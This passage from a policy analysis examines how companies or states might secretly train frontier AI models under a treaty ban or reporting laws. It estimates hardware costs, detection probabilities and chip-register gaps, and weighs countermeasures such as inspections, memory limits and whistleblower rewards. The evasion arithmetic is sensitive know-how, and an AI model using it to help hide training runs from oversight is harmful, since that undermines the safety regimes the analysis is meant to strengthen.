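The formula assumes steady progress and a single purchase of hardware. If a developer can add chips during a run, it has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, so spending no longer enters the calculation. Epoch AI now prefers this version and estimates a limit of 8.6 months under current conditions, with a 90 per cent range from 6.1 to 14.2 months. The same change raises the treaty figure only from 740 days to about 790. A ban would then make the longest worthwhile run about three times as long, instead of five times.

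Rahman's two-year prices for hidden hardware therefore suit a ban but are too low for reporting laws, which do not slow anyone down. The last two columns below assume the same work is done within the shorter time limits, using simple arithmetic on Rahman's totals.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Two years | 8.6 months | 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | $4.5 million | $8.6 million |
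| 10^25 | $31 million | $87 million | $166 million |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.5 billion |

These purchase prices are minimums, because spreading the run over more copies of the model would waste more compute. The net cost rises less steeply, because hardware used for only a few months keeps more of its resale value. Even so, an evader would need at least three to five times as much money up front under a reporting law as under a ban.

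A long run also gives the authorities more time to find it. Rahman notes that a faster run exposes the evader in a different way, since it takes more equipment, premises and staff. These effects can cancel out. If an operation has a 2 per cent chance of discovery each month, it has a 39 per cent chance over 740 days. An operation 5.4 times as large would finish in 4.5 months, and if its monthly risk grew in proportion to its size, its total risk would also be 39 per cent. The slow run then costs a fifth as much for the same risk, so a ban would tend to produce small operations that last for years. If size adds nothing to the risk, the fast run has only a 9 per cent chance of discovery and might be worth the extra money.

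### The reward when rivals stop

A ban also makes a successful secret run more valuable. Competitors who comply can't train above the limit, so even a slow and wasteful secret project moves ahead of them. Under a disclosure rule, they could keep training and share what they learn, while the secret project would work alone.

The argument is stronger for the ban than for the disclosure rules now in force. Reports under SB 53 and the EU Act go mostly to the authorities, so competitors learn little from them. A secret project's researchers can read everyone else's published research and add their own discoveries. Under those laws, the project is held back mainly by the stealth penalty and the loss of open sales.

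The growth rates in the formula can be used to estimate roughly how much a developer gains from its rivals' restraint. If the rest of the field improves at rate g, a model with twice the effective compute of any other stays ahead for ln(2)/g years, which is about three months today and 17 months under the treaty. If the 450-million-dollar model in the worked example earns all its value while it is ahead, the treaty's 5.4 times longer lead would make it worth about 2.4 billion dollars.

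| | Model worth $450 million | Model worth $2.4 billion | The same, if secrecy halves its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from hiding, $ million | 57 | 1,641 | 669 |
| Payoff from obeying, $ million | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of detection above which obeying pays more | 21.5% | 85% | 70% |

So a ban may need to catch most evaders to deter them, where detection of one in five was almost enough before.

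That result assumes the hidden model starts out ahead, but a model trained from scratch at any affordable scale would not. Even Rahman's 3.8 billion dollars of hidden hardware could support a run only about one-twentieth the size of the largest open runs of 2025, and the treaty would let the owners of those models keep them in service. If the evader's software improved by 50 percent a year, closing the gap would take about seven years. A company therefore has little reason to train a model in secret when it can legally rent a better one.

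An evader could close the gap faster by starting from an existing model, since many are free for anyone to download. For that reason, Scher and colleagues cap further training at 10^23 operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. But by their own assumptions, a cluster just under the registration size could reach that cap in about 73 days, and a developer on that scale would face almost no stealth penalty. They foresee that the technical body might have to lower the registration size. Lowering it to 8 H100-equivalents, for example, would double the time.

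Better software threatens the treaty more than patience does. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, a result that takes 10^26 operations now will take 10^24 in about four years. At the slower rate Rahman assumes for the treaty, the same reduction would take more than eleven years. Progress can also come in jumps, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. They therefore want to restrict research, including work on training methods that could be used outside monitored facilities, although they concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

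### What a ban adds to the cost of evasion

Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing chips through sales records, mandatory declarations, power use and intelligence. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to a registered site, and owners would need its approval to move them. Untracked chips would become scarcer and probably more expensive.

A chip register could plausibly prevent very large hidden runs, but smaller ones would need only a tiny share of the world's chips to go unregistered. At the draft's price of about 31,000 dollars for an H100, Rahman's 31 million dollars for a run of 10^25 operations would buy at most 1,000 of them. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a register that missed one chip in 22,000 would leave enough for the run. At 10^26, by the same arithmetic,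 an evader would need about 120,000 chips, or one in 180.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably track clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Their timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters the treaty covers.

The register could also count memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that the draft's definition of a cluster would now include any with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An evader would have to spread the same work over about five times as many sites. The post claims this "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman's paper, published a month later with the full model, puts the increase at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25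 operations, which would raise the hardware cost from 31 million dollars to about 46 million.

Raising the stealth penalty by half is enough to deter some evaders. In the worked example, an increase from 3 to 4.5 turns a $57 million profit on the $450 million model into a $93 million loss. The developer of the $2.4 billion model would still gain almost $1.5 billion. For such developers, the memory limit matters more because it forces them to involve more people.

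Every extra site needs people to buy, install and maintain the equipment, any of whom could reveal it. The draft treaty would require countries to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and to offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues mention cash rewards only as an option, because other governments might see them as payments to citizens for betraying their country. Rahman is more supportive of rewards, and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reports of chip smuggling.

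Rewards for reporting could make a large difference. An 85 per cent chance of discovery would deter the developer of the 2.4-billion model. If each person who knew of the run had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, about 380 people would have to know to reach that level. If a reward raised each person's chance of reporting to 2 per cent, about 95 people would be enough.

The treaty would also allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours. That is close to the 18 a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites, according to Rahman. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* expresses confidence in inspection generally, and compares an unapproved run with inspectors on site to a plane trying to take off without the control tower noticing.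 The comparison suits a registered data centre, where inspectors already work, but an evader would train somewhere else.

Rahman rates each countermeasure separately against states and against everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
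| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and the highest rating depends on chips that can prove their location. Chips already in use cannot do this, and Rahman expects they never will.

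### Companies that might evade

A company would have to hide from its own government, which can demand sales records, question technicians and pose as a seller of illegal chips. Rahman expects investigators to easily notice private purchases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Purchases of $31 million or $46 million would stand out less.

The largest AI companies would have the most to lose by cheating. Under the treaty, they could keep selling their existing models without the threat of a better one, and could stop paying for research and training. A company that cheated would put that business at risk. If secrecy halved the value of the 2.4-billion model, the developer would obey as long as getting caught would cost it more than about 3.1 billion dollars of lawful business. Anthropic spent 2.7 billion dollars on computing for its customers in 2025, so its business is presumably worth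 much more than 3.1 billion.

A firm without a successful model of its own has less to lose, but also less to gain because it couldn't sell what it trained. The most plausible private evader is therefore a firm that can profit from a model while keeping it secret, perhaps in trading or in its own research, with only a small and loyal staff. Such a firm would still gain nothing by evading the treaty unless its hidden model beat the ones it could legally rent.

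### States that might evade

Scher and colleagues name secret state-backed projects within the coalition as one of the two main threats to the treaty, along with countries that stay outside it. They doubt that registers can give enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines its own search for chips, and they admit that foreign intelligence may be unable to see inside military facilities. Countries could end up "weighing the risk of a covert project" against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

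The Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services. The draft supports those services by giving both countries all the information that the technical body collects.

Penalties would start with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware, and the Council would review the action afterwards. These threats would add heavily to F in the decision rule for a small country, but they are much less credible between two nuclear powers.

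A state's decision also depends on what it expects of its rivals. Let W be the worth of a lead that nobody else has, X the harm that a state avoids by having its own project when its rival has one, and E the expected cost of cheating, including sanctions. If the state thinks its rival is cheating with probability u, it gains by cheating when

(1 − u)W + uX > E.

With invented values of 10 for W, 30 for X and 12 for E, a state cheats once it puts u, the chance that a rival has a project, above 10 per cent. Inspections therefore help by raising E and lowering u. Even an honest government has reason to welcome them, because they stop its rivals from cheating out of fear.

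Scher and colleagues think the incentive to cheat is not real, since a race to superintelligence would be bad for everyone, including the winner. If governments believed this, W would be negative. With W at −20 and the other values unchanged, a state would cheat only if it put the chance of a rival's project above 64 per cent. If it also believed that its own project would offer no protection, X would be zero and it would never cheat. The treaty therefore depends less on its inspectors than on whether leaders share this view of the danger. A government that did not would expect cheating to bring a long, exclusive lead, which is the most an evader can gain from a ban.

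Leaving openly would be no easier for such a government. A member must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before it leaves. These terms discourage members from building up chips and then leaving, but they also make cheating a better option than withdrawal for a member that wants superintelligence.

Countries outside the treaty would not be bound by its limit, which is why Scher and colleagues insist on global enforcement. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, but there were no enforcement elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

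### Moving from reporting to a ban

Scher and colleagues also outline steps by which governments might reach the treaty, which they present as a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The United States and China would first make joint declarations and begin to track chips. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, including data centre locations, and notify each other before major training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test the inspection methods, and a full treaty would follow.

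*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) examines an agreement close to the reporting stage, in which the two countries would have to declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. This is weaker than a cap, but it reduces surprise. Daley thinks it could work if neither side expects a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would refuse, because advance warning would help only its rival.

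Verification carries its own risk, because inspectors who can check a data centre may also learn secrets from it. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A similar compromise on AI might cover large data centres but not small clusters, which would leave open the route that Rahman describes.

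Under the decision rule, developers who may still train have almost nothing to gain by hiding, so governments that start by requiring reports can build an accurate record of chips and test their inspectors before a ban gives anyone a strong reason to cheat. The record would be less complete if government laboratories expected the ban and hid chips from the start, and Scher and colleagues warn that a gradual search for clusters gives states more chances to hide them.

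Delay also makes the later stages harder. Scher and colleagues point out that if software keeps improving threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents today would have to fall to about five after one year of reporting and to fewer than two after another, when inspectors would be looking for single machines.
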